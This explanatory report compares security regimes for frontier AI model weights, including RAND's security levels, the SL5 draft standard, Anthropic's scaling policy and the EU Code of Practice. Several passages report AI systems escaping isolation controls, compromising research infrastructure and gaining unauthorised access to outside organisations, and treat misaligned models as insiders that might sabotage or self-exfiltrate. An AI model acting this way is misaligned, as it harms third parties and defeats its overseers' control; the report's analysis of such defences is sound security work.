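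Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the levels without committing the company to reach one alone. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that the industry recommendations name RAND level 4 and call for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic's own safeguards still follow its ASL-3 standard, which belongs to a separate scale and does not mean RAND level 3.

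Under the earlier policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example. Anthropic worries that a careful company could fall behind less careful ones, which would make the world less safe.

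This argument has some merit, since strict security slows research and a rival that skips it gains time. But stolen weights are dangerous whatever competitors do, and a company can reduce that risk on its own. thezvi similarly argues that Anthropic should try very hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do.

The policy is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) said when announcing version 3.0, and the company changes it often. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, three months later. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also refers to RAND's work, so the levels have some influence beyond companies' own policies.

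A company's policy describes the security it intends to have, which may differ from what an outsider would find. RAND did not design its levels as a compliance scheme, and it calls judging real systems against them "challenging and even controversial". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports, but thezvi notes that the company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the top level would take at least five years to reach, which suggests that developers are still far from it, but the estimate is not an assessment of any particular company.

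### Objections to the levels

One objection is that the scale rests on expert judgement instead of data. Nobody has compared thefts at companies on different RAND levels, and the percentages could seem more precise than they are.

RAND replies that data on detected attacks would also be misleading. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of major state operations they know of never become public. A purely statistical method would therefore underestimate the strongest attackers. This is a good reason to use expert judgement, but not a reason to trust every score. The ranking of the classes is more reliable than the difference between, for example, a score of 3 and a score of 4.

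As with IEC 62443, a company could have every control listed for its level and still have a gap that an attacker could use. RAND reduces this risk by including more realistic testing at higher levels. At level 4, for example, the testers need experience with foreign intelligence services, and a team tries to get information out of the protected environment. RAND also warns that extra spending on defenses against one category of attack does not make up for weak defenses against another.

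RAND defines its classes of attacker largely by people, time and money, but AI agents could let one criminal with an OC2 budget of $10,000 do the work of ten professionals, which is an OC3 ability. Because RAND defines each class as "comparable to" a team of a certain size, this operation should count as OC3 even if software replaced most of the team. The classes would still be usable, but RAND's examples of who belongs in each would be out of date, and developers would face many more OC3 operations.

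The success estimates from 2024 would also need revising. RAND marked seven of the 38 attacks as likely to change quickly, including social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and all five attacks specific to AI. AI may help less with an armed break-in or with keeping a planted employee in place for years. Defenders can use AI agents too, for example to find software flaws before an attacker does. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's own coding assistants could reveal restricted research to employees who shouldn't see it.

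Estimates of attackers' costs can mislead even without AI. RAND points out that a state may already have developed an attack for another target, so using it again costs far less. A developer who assumes that nobody would spend $500,000 to develop the attack could therefore underestimate the risk. Common Criteria points call for similar caution because they do not show whether the attacker has already done most of the work.

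Cost to the developer is probably the hardest objection to answer. RAND's benchmark for level 3 is a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger. At a company with 200 employees, that is 12% of the workforce, and the level 4 benchmark of about 100 security staff would be half. Large developers can afford this more easily, but they would still lose some speed and convenience.

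Better tools can reduce the conflict by letting researchers do most of their work through a secure interface, so that fewer of them need direct access to the weights. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built level 5 facilities for running trained models, with links that carry data in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software. That may be tolerable for a finished model that answers customers' questions, but it would make work much harder for researchers who change their code every day.

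Shared rules could also ease the worry about falling behind competitors. In a separate study of compliance in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, RAND identifies four elements of an effective regime: capable institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The 2024 levels could inform the requirements but do not cover the other three elements.

### Where the developer stands

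The frontier developer in the example already lets researchers use the weights without copying them and requires two people to approve any export. These controls resemble RAND level 3, and isolating its most sensitive machines is a step towards level 4. But the developer cannot claim level 3 without meeting the level's other requirements, which include the insider programme, the elite testers and two independent layers of security.

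A developer that expects state intelligence services to try to steal its weights should aim for at least level 4. If it thinks a leading state would make the theft a top priority, it needs level 5, for which a separate draft standard sets out detailed controls. The second developer from the section on ISO/IEC 42001, which planned only for criminals and staff, would aim for level 3, and an ISO/IEC certificate would not show the difference between the two.

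The hospital does not need to meet any of RAND's security levels, because RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of public weights. It can protect its patient notes without building defences meant for a frontier model.

RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, but says that a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest work early. The frontier developer could therefore start planning a data centre with hardware limits on outgoing data while it is still hiring the security team it needs for level 3.

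## The SL5 draft standard: rewriting generic controls for the strongest state attackers

RAND only outlines its level 5, which is not enough for someone who has to order chips or design a building. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is filling in the detail. Version 0.1 of its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out what each of 43 controls should mean when the attacker is a leading state. The task force updated the web edition on 4 June 2026, but *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still gives the version as 0.1.

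### The authors and their attacker

The task force is a project of a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Six people signed the draft, and about 100 technical participants helped with it. The signatories thank, among others, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but add that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Developers' security staff therefore helped to shape the text, but the task force is not an official standards body. No national bodies voted on the draft, and it has no scheme for conformity assessment.

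The attacker profile is RAND's OC5 class almost word for word: operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

RAND considered only the theft of weights, while Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect secret research, the data that goes into models, and model outputs. They aim to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The draft specifies the attacker, but the company still decides which models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need this protection.

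The SL5 draft standard's main scenario is a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would get more of its value from running its models internally and less from selling access to them. It could therefore more easily accept a network with no outside connection, which would ruin a business that serves millions of customers.

Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, since it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They leave controls specific to that danger for a later version, though it is already a practical concern. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal security tests in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company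 that hosts AI models.

### Why the draft is a partial overlay

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's generic catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and could easily adopt an overlay, and because it shows exactly what SL5 adds. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government, counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements in the catalogue. The draft has 43, about 4% of that number. One of the 43, on keeping an inventory of suppliers, comes from separate NIST guidance on supply chains.

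A company that implemented only these 43 controls would be badly protected. The SL5 draft standard says that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, and the full version is planned to build on Impact Level 6. The unsigned prototype *SL5 Control Catalog* describes that level as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information.

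Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. A chip maker has to design security features into a processor before the design goes to the factory, so a developer that asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later chip. Constructing shielded buildings and vetting staff also take a long time. The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do that only if they have done the slow work beforehand.

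The timetable looks optimistic. Gekker and colleagues estimated that the top level would take at least five years, so a company starting in 2026 would reach it in 2031 at the earliest. Gekker is thanked in the draft, so even people close to the project seem to disagree about the date. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research.

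### Three controls side by side

The draft describes a network with no external connections. The network contains "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas for systems that work directly on the weights, such as those that train or run a model. The table shows the generic text of three controls and what Thiergart and colleagues added to each.

| Control | Generic text from NIST | Filled-in value | Added guidance |
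|---|---|---|---|
| AC-4(15), detecting unsanctioned information | Examine information that moves between security domains for (blank: unsanctioned information) and block it in line with (blank: policy) | Unsanctioned information means poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples; the policy stays blank | Screen everything a model could read, apply stricter thresholds to riskier data, use detectors that resist attempts to bypass them |
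| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Require two people to authorise (blank: commands or other actions) | None | Concentrate on operations that involve covered models or their encryption keys; one of the two people must be a weight custodian |
| CM-7(5), authorised software | List (blank: programs), block all others and review the list every (blank: period) | None | In Weight Enclaves, run only code that the company has tested and signed, and ban interactive coding |

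An ordinary company might fill the first blank in AC-4(15) with viruses or customer records. The AI developer's entry covers content aimed at the model, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules.

Suppose the developer buys a million scientific papers as training data. Under a related control, the papers first arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where automated detectors screen them. Papers that pass can move on, and papers that fail go into quarantine, where a person reviews all of them or a sample. A paper written skilfully enough to look normal therefore never reaches a reviewer. The SL5 draft standard's overview describes external data as passing through both automated detection and human review, but the control requires human review only for quarantined data.

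The filled-in value describes types of attack, and a developer worried only about amateur attackers could fill in the same words. The standard addresses state attackers in the guidance, under which detectors have to withstand people who study them and try to evade them.

AC-3(2) requires two people to authorize certain actions, and a bank could use the generic text unchanged for large payments. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to model weights, where they say it matters more than usual because a private company cannot vet its staff well enough to rule out a foreign agent. They suggest enforcing it technically, for example by splitting an encryption key so that neither person can use it alone.

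A patient attacker can still get round the control by recruiting two people. Suppose a developer has 50 custodians and two work for the same foreign service. If custodians choose their own partners, the two can pair up. If the company assigns pairs at random, there are 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 possible pairs, so the chance that a given operation goes to the two agents is 1 in 1,225. Over 1,000 operations, the chance that they get at least one is 1 − (1,224/1,225)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 56%. NIST's generic discussion already recommends rotating these duties, which works well against an attacker in a hurry, but if the attacker can wait years, the company also needs to limit what any pair can do.

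The generic text of CM-7(5) could apply to any office that blocks unapproved programs, but the SL5 draft goes much further by banning interactive coding in a Weight Enclave. Researchers often type a few lines, look at the result and type a few more. Under the ban, they would have to write the code elsewhere, have it tested and signed, and then send it in. RAND's level 3 is less strict because it lets researchers use weights freely in an isolated room.

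Outside the enclaves but within the closed network, people and AI models can run code that has not had a full human review, as long as it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. This lets much of the automated research continue quickly.

The guidance calls for software testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model" and refers to another control, SA-11, for how to do it. SA-11's guidance covers counterfeit detection, the origin of components, configuration settings and physical inspection. It does not specify how thoroughly to search software for a flaw that a state might have planted. A developer could therefore cite the nation-state threat model and still choose a modest test.

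The three examples are fairly typical of the draft. In the March text, 19 of the 43 controls have at least one blank or choice filled in, 17 leave every blank for the organisation to fill in, and seven have no blanks. Most of the new material is in the guidance. The guidance uses "must" in places, so some of it is evidently meant to be binding, but the draft does not mark which parts.

### Building the rooms

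The catalogue had no control that directly covered the construction of secure buildings, so Thiergart and colleagues turned to Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). US intelligence agencies use it for rooms where they handle their most sensitive information. The draft applies a version of the directive's rules to "Red Zones", which must contain every machine on the closed network and every place from which staff can use it.

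A Red Zone must have continuous walls, floor and ceiling that keep conversations from being heard outside. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them. Everyone enters through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow a colleague in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if secrets are locked away, and within five if they are not.

Other rules deal with electronic leaks. Computers give off faint radio signals and disturb their power supply, and a skilled listener can sometimes reconstruct information from either. Red Zones must have radio shielding and filtered power, and must exclude wireless devices. Racks that process covered models need a second layer of shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. A criminal group would rarely attempt such eavesdropping, so a company planning only for criminals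 would have no reason to pay for the shielding.

The SL5 draft standard changes the government's rules in two important ways. It replaces government security clearances with its own staff vetting scheme, and it has the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the building. The certifying official therefore works for the company that wants the building approved, and Thiergart and colleagues ask in an appendix whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They also suspect that the directive needs updating for AI data centres.

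### What the attacker profile adds

The generic text supplies the actions, such as getting a second approval or blocking unlisted software, and wording that developers and assessors already know how to use. Neither depends on who the attacker is. For ten of the 43 controls, the guidance largely refers readers to NIST's general advice on supply chains, so the attacker profile influenced little beyond the decision to include those controls.

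Elsewhere, the profile determines how strict a control is and which other defences the company should assume have failed. For instance, the generic control SC-29 calls for diverse technologies in components that the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues apply it to the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, and require at least two in a row from different manufacturers. One device would be enough for most companies, but a second makes sense if the attacker may know a secret flaw in the first.

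The SL5 draft standard requires hardened, alarmed conduits for cables carrying any traffic that leaves a Red Zone from a Weight Enclave, even if the traffic is encrypted. Government rules for secure rooms require these conduits only for unencrypted traffic.

For SC-7(10), the control against data leaving a system, NIST suggested in its January outline for predictive AI that the frequency of leak tests depend on how sensitive the data is. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware limit on how much data can leave a Weight Enclave, as RAND does from level 4 upwards. Developers could stay under the limit by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

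Thiergart and colleagues do not say how low the limit should be. Whether the attack would succeed depends largely on the gigabytes allowed per month and the weeks of testing, and neither follows directly from an attacker profile of 1,000 people and $1 billion. An assessor could confirm that a developer has a hardware limit and two encryption devices, but would need another way to judge whether they would stop this attacker.

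### Vetting, detection and long-distance links

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge unresolved questions, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. They sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Every employee completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. But the company can use only sources that private employers may lawfully consult, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

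Developers are already trying to counter state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for internal risks. Anthropic also told investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. Former intelligence officers bring experience, but hiring them does not give a company access to the government files they used to consult. Vetting staff against the strongest state attackers probably requires some government involvement.

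Methods for detecting adversarial content are even less settled. The SL5 draft calls the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", so AC-4(15) requires detection that nobody can yet do well enough. ISO/IEC's rule that requirements be objectively verifiable would probably exclude it from an ISO/IEC standard. As a partial remedy, developers would record which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so that they could scan it again when detectors improve. This would help them find poisoned data that earlier scans missed, but a model that had already learned from it would need repair or retraining.

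The SL5 draft standard also leaves open whether even several encryption devices can protect a long-distance link from a state. For now, it prohibits network connections between Weight Enclaves at different sites. Anything above the data limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Developers that train one model across several data centres usually combine the results thousands of times a day, which is too often for couriers to carry the drives. The draft mentions a "speculative" alternative that would combine them once a day, and notes that training across sites may be infeasible.

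### Reactions from developers, critics and governments

The draft has drawn little public reaction, and most of the debate is about how far developers are from the level it describes. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December, in which two people familiar with security reviews said that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND level 3. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

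That objection to the exact rating is reasonable, but Anthropic concedes much of the underlying criticism. According to Faisal, its August risk report describes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets that standard and that it is investing heavily to do so.

Critics want governments to step in. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and should be required to. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility and should not be a private business decision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, proposes a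 national effort to reach the highest one. OpenAI also asks governments to require frontier developers to secure their systems, but it does not propose using the SL5 draft to do so.

In 2026 the US government's standards agency, NIST, released its own draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. Such a body could adopt the SL5 draft, but companies that have to pay for the measures would then help decide how strict they are.

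### Cost and lost productivity

Thiergart and colleagues give no estimate of cost or lost productivity, which is a serious gap in a document meant to persuade companies to start building. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that stronger security could cost the developers dearly. Some of the burden is possible to estimate from the rules themselves:

- Two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone "at all times". Taken literally, that is 336 hours of work a week, or nine full-time staff for each zone before anyone takes a holiday.
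- If testing and signing took one working day per change, a researcher who now tries ten small changes to code in a day, each depending on the last, would need two weeks.
- Only people cleared to SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, but every place from which staff can use the closed network is in a Red Zone. The company would have to clear most of its researchers to the level meant for weight custodians, or have custodians escort them all day.

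The escort rule looks like a mistake, or at least something a later version will have to relax. Clearing hundreds of people to the top level would weaken the main reason for having that level.

The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends cheap early work that barely disturbs developers, such as laying extra network cables before anyone needs them or recording (with consent) which websites employees rely on. This fits the task force's plan to do the slow work first and accept the disruption only when the danger justifies it. This approach does not help much with the largest expenses, because a developer has to pay for a shielded building whether or not it ever switches to SL5.

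### Why the hospital should not use it

The hospital has no covered model to protect, and the draft's measures would obstruct its work. Doctors need summaries next to the live patient records, often on a ward, and could not visit a windowless room with an escort each time. A network with no outside connections could not receive a referral letter by email. If the system had to hold a letter until someone reviewed a false alarm, doctors might treat an emergency patient without it. NIST warns in its generic discussion of dual authorisation that waiting for a second person can be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response.

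The hospital's money would do more good elsewhere. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports on an open letter with more than 100 signatories, warning that hospitals could soon face attacks that use AI. Prompt software updates and tested backups would help against those attacks, while shielding against stray radio signals would hardly help. NIST assumes a moderate baseline in its outline for predictive AI, which fits the hospital much better than Impact Level 6.

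The hospital can still use the generic text of the same controls and fill in the blanks itself. Under AC-3(2), it could keep its two-person rule for replacing the model file but let one doctor correct a summary. Under AC-4(15), it could screen incoming letters for hidden instructions and show any suspicious letter to the doctor unsummarised, so care continues while someone investigates.

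## The EU Code of Practice: the developer names the attackers it must resist

The SL5 draft standard specifies its attacker in detail, but no company has to follow it. By contrast, Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the market, to give these models and the machines that hold them an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A Code of Practice explains how to do this, but largely lets developers choose which attackers to defend against.

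Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides safety and security into ten commitments, and the sixth covers theft of a model and unauthorised access to it. Signing is voluntary, and a provider can demonstrate compliance in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025). Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

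### The Security Goal

Under Measure 6.1, a developer defines a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The developer must also consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later, since more capable models are more valuable to steal.

The measure does not mention states, so it covers a foreign intelligence service only if the developer expects one to attack. Samwald and colleagues don't specify how much evidence should lead a developer to expect such an attack. It seems fairly clear that frontier developers do expect one, since a company that recruits former intelligence officers to counter espionage could hardly deny it.

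The measure also does not specify how capable the attackers it mentions are. A "non-state" outsider could be a lone amateur or a team of professionals, whom RAND puts in different classes. A developer could write "criminal groups" in its goal without making clear which it meant, so the Code does not require a full attacker profile.

The developer's choice is not completely free, because its security has to keep the risks from theft acceptable. It sets and justifies the criteria for that itself. For the risk of cyberattacks, the reasoning might go like this:

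1. The developer defines tiers of capability. The top tier is a model that can break into a power grid's control systems without expert help.
2. It describes in advance what security a model in that tier would need.
3. It tests its new model and finds that the model has reached the tier.
4. It considers who could misuse a stolen copy, and leaves a safety margin in case attackers get round its defences.
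5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it has to take measures such as strengthening security or holding the model back.

If the developer concluded in step 4 that a hostile state could use a stolen copy of its model to cut off a city's power, it would struggle to justify a security goal that covered only criminals.

### Twenty-five objectives

Measure 6.2 requires developers to meet their goal with "appropriate" mitigations, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix contains 25 objectives in five groups, each with at least one listed mitigation.

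| Group | Objectives | Example of an objective | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | 4 | Make it harder to exploit software flaws | Regular updates |
| Unreleased weights | 6 | Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and places that hold the weights |
| Interfaces to the weights | 4 | Reduce the risk that the weights leak out | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on the rate of output |
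| Insiders | 4 | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems |
| Assurance | 7 | Check that defences against insiders work | Periodic integrity tests of staff |

As in the SL5 draft, insiders include AI models that might escape or sabotage the developer's work.

A developer can replace a listed mitigation with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the list includes encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. A developer might instead keep its keys in a dedicated device that serves a whole data centre. It would have to explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, how the alternative achieves the same objective.

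Most of the listed mitigations are generic, and the list is the same whatever the Security Goal. The goal affects how strict the developer makes each one. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and, following RAND's advice, the developer assumes a thief needs only a tenth of that, or 100 GB. If the servers can release 10 GB a month, the theft takes ten months. That may be long enough to defeat a criminal group with several months to spend, but not an intelligence operation with a year. A limit of 1 GB a month would extend the theft to more than eight years.

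ETSI requires AI systems to "withstand" attacks but does not specify how strong those attacks may be. The Security Goal could specify this if the developer describes its attackers precisely enough to calculate a limit like this one.

The Code requires at least 256-bit encryption and a check at least every six months of who and what may access the weights. Other requirements are less specific. Developers should limit how many people have less protected access to the weights, but the Code sets no maximum, whereas RAND sets one of 20 people at level 3. Independent security reviews are necessary only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer will often be the one to judge whether it is.

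### Staging and the exemption for weaker models

Developers may introduce the mitigations in stages as a model becomes more capable. This is reasonable for an early version with limited capabilities, but some defences, such as shielded buildings, take years to prepare. The Code partly addresses this lead time by requiring developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The AI Office can compare the estimated date with the developer's construction plans.

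A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is similar to RAND's view of public weights, in that a thief who can download a better model gains little by stealing a weaker one.

However, Samwald and colleagues don't explain how to compare two models when each is better at something. A closed model might write worse essays than a downloadable one but answer questions about viruses more accurately. Given the Code's purpose, a sensible reading is that a closed model doesn't qualify for the exemption if it is better at anything dangerous.

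The exemption also makes more sense for theft than for sabotage. If thousands of companies use a model through its developer's servers, someone who planted a backdoor in it could do a great deal of harm, even if a better model were free to download. Commitment 6 would not require the developer to protect the model, though other laws may.

### What the developer has to report

Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report that covers:

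- its Security Goal
- all the security mitigations it has implemented
- how they meet the goal, and how far they align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights
- its reasons for replacing any listed mitigation

The developer also includes any available reports from independent security reviews, subject to confidentiality. Small companies may give less detail.

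The regulator learns much more about attackers from this than it would from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The public may learn far less, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risks. Some secrecy is justified, but naming the class of attacker would usually reveal much less than a full list of defences. It could still reveal that a developer was unable to defend against a state.

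### How the fixed level disappeared

The experts received 354 responses to the first draft of the Code and 336 to the second. The first draft covered safety and security in a single measure, while the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave security its own commitment. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the security measures "overly prescriptive" and asked for measures based on risk and outcomes.

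The experts responded by setting a required outcome. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, asked developers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". They explained that this would give developers more flexibility than a list of specific measures. The final Code reversed much of that arrangement:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
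|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well-resourced, motivated non-state attackers, and human or AI insiders | Non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors" |
| Minimum strength | RAND level 3 or equivalent | None |
| When to do more | At least RAND level 4 if the developer reasonably foresees OC4 attackers | When the developer's own goal or risk assessment requires it |
| Specific measures | Illustrative examples | Expected, unless the developer uses an alternative |
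| Secret techniques and training code | Covered alongside the weights | Not mentioned in the security commitment |

The third draft set the minimum attacker that developers had to resist, but left them fairly free to choose their security measures. The final Code lists the measures instead, and developers have fairly wide discretion to define the attackers they must resist.

The drafts came with notes on the main changes, but the final chapter has none, so readers have to infer why level 3 disappeared. Industry pressure is an obvious explanation, but there is little evidence for it. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another paper in the lobby register, asked the experts to simplify the Code and merge the security commitment with others, but did not object to RAND's level.

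Proportionality was probably one reason the experts removed level 3. The third draft would have held every covered model to at least that level, including those a thief could do little harm with. The final text lets the goal vary with a model's capabilities and exempts weaker models. But the experts could have kept level 3 for models above a certain capability, so proportionality alone doesn't explain its removal.

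### Signatories and their goals

Early signatories of the Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI says its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

The nearest public equivalents to Security Goals are in companies' safety policies. Google's 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND levels 2 to 4, depending on what a model could do. Anthropic's policy that year aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. Its August 2026 risk report had similar exclusions.

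Anthropic's example shows that a company can name its attackers publicly without publishing a guide to its defences. It also shows that the word "expected" can matter a great deal. A developer may well expect an attacker it cannot yet stop, and Measure 6.1 appears to require the developer to include that attacker in its goal anyway.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

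The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity as well as safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

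Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that two incidents that summer had prompted the requests. In one, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

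The Code's sandboxes are relevant here, but its security commitment mainly concerns attacks on a developer's models, whereas these models attacked other organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

Checking a Security Goal properly takes people who understand both intelligence services and data centres. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which could help if a developer's engineers know that its defences fall short of its goal.

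### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". That phrase covers every attacker without specifying any, and developers do not have to say which ones they could stop. The public can read the framework, apart from any redactions, whereas a European Security Goal might go only to the regulator.

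### Should developers choose?

The case for letting developers choose is much the same as for ISO/IEC 42001, but stronger because models change so quickly. A regulator that specified one attacker in 2025 might have required too little security a year later. The developer also knows best what its model can do and who has tried to break in. Samwald and colleagues add that developers who find more efficient ways to achieve equal or better security advance the state of the art, which a rigid rule could discourage.

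Critics object that the regulator has to rely too much on companies' own definitions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office enforces rules partly according to providers' own criteria, which are hard to compare. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' safety choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly objects that companies use different methods and reporting formats for biological risk tests.

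Both criticisms apply to Security Goals. If one developer plans for "sophisticated criminals" and another for "advanced non-state groups", the AI Office cannot tell which has the more demanding goal. It could ask every developer to state its goal using RAND's classes, or any common scale that covers skill, time, money and access. Developers already have to report how far their security aligns with relevant guidance, so the extra work would be small.

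The AI Office could do this by issuing guidance, which signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a precedent. It interprets the commitment on who manages risk inside a company and includes a detailed checklist. A similar document on Measure 6.1 could explain when a developer should expect a state to attack.

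Even with a common scale, developers would still have an incentive to name weaker attackers. A developer that names a state intelligence service has to show how it would resist one, and it risks corrective measures if it can't. The more candid developer could therefore face more regulatory trouble than one that names only criminals, even with better security. Setting a minimum attacker that developers of the most capable models must resist, as in the third draft, would reduce this problem.

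### The two developers' goals

The frontier developer in the example plans for attacks by criminals, staff and state services. It could write its goal as resisting "OC3 outsiders, employees with access to the weights, our own models, and OC4 state operations". It would then have to explain how its controls, which only resemble RAND level 3, could stop an OC4 operation.

The second developer, which rated theft by a state as unlikely, could list only criminals and staff as the attackers it must resist. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have little basis to object, but the AI Office could compare the two developers' reports and ask why companies with equally valuable weights expect different attackers. The lack of incidents so far would be a poor reason to leave out states if the second developer's own tests showed that a stolen copy would be useful for attacking power grids.

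The Code lets developers phase in protections as capabilities grow, but not simply because their defences are late. The first developer could therefore put off protection against states until its next model only if it showed that the theft of its current model by a state would be an acceptable risk. If it couldn't, it would have to improve its security before going any further with its current model.

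## Why standards bodies seldom write requirements for a particular attacker

A draft of the EU's Code of Practice set a minimum level of attacker that developers had to resist, but a later version removed it. Most of the other standards never had one. Standards bodies rarely publish reasons for leaving something out, so explanations have to rely on their procedures, their past disputes and the incentives of the people involved. Seven explanations seem plausible, some much more so than others.

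### A text for every organisation

The simplest explanation is scope, since no single attacker would suit both a sole trader and a frontier developer.

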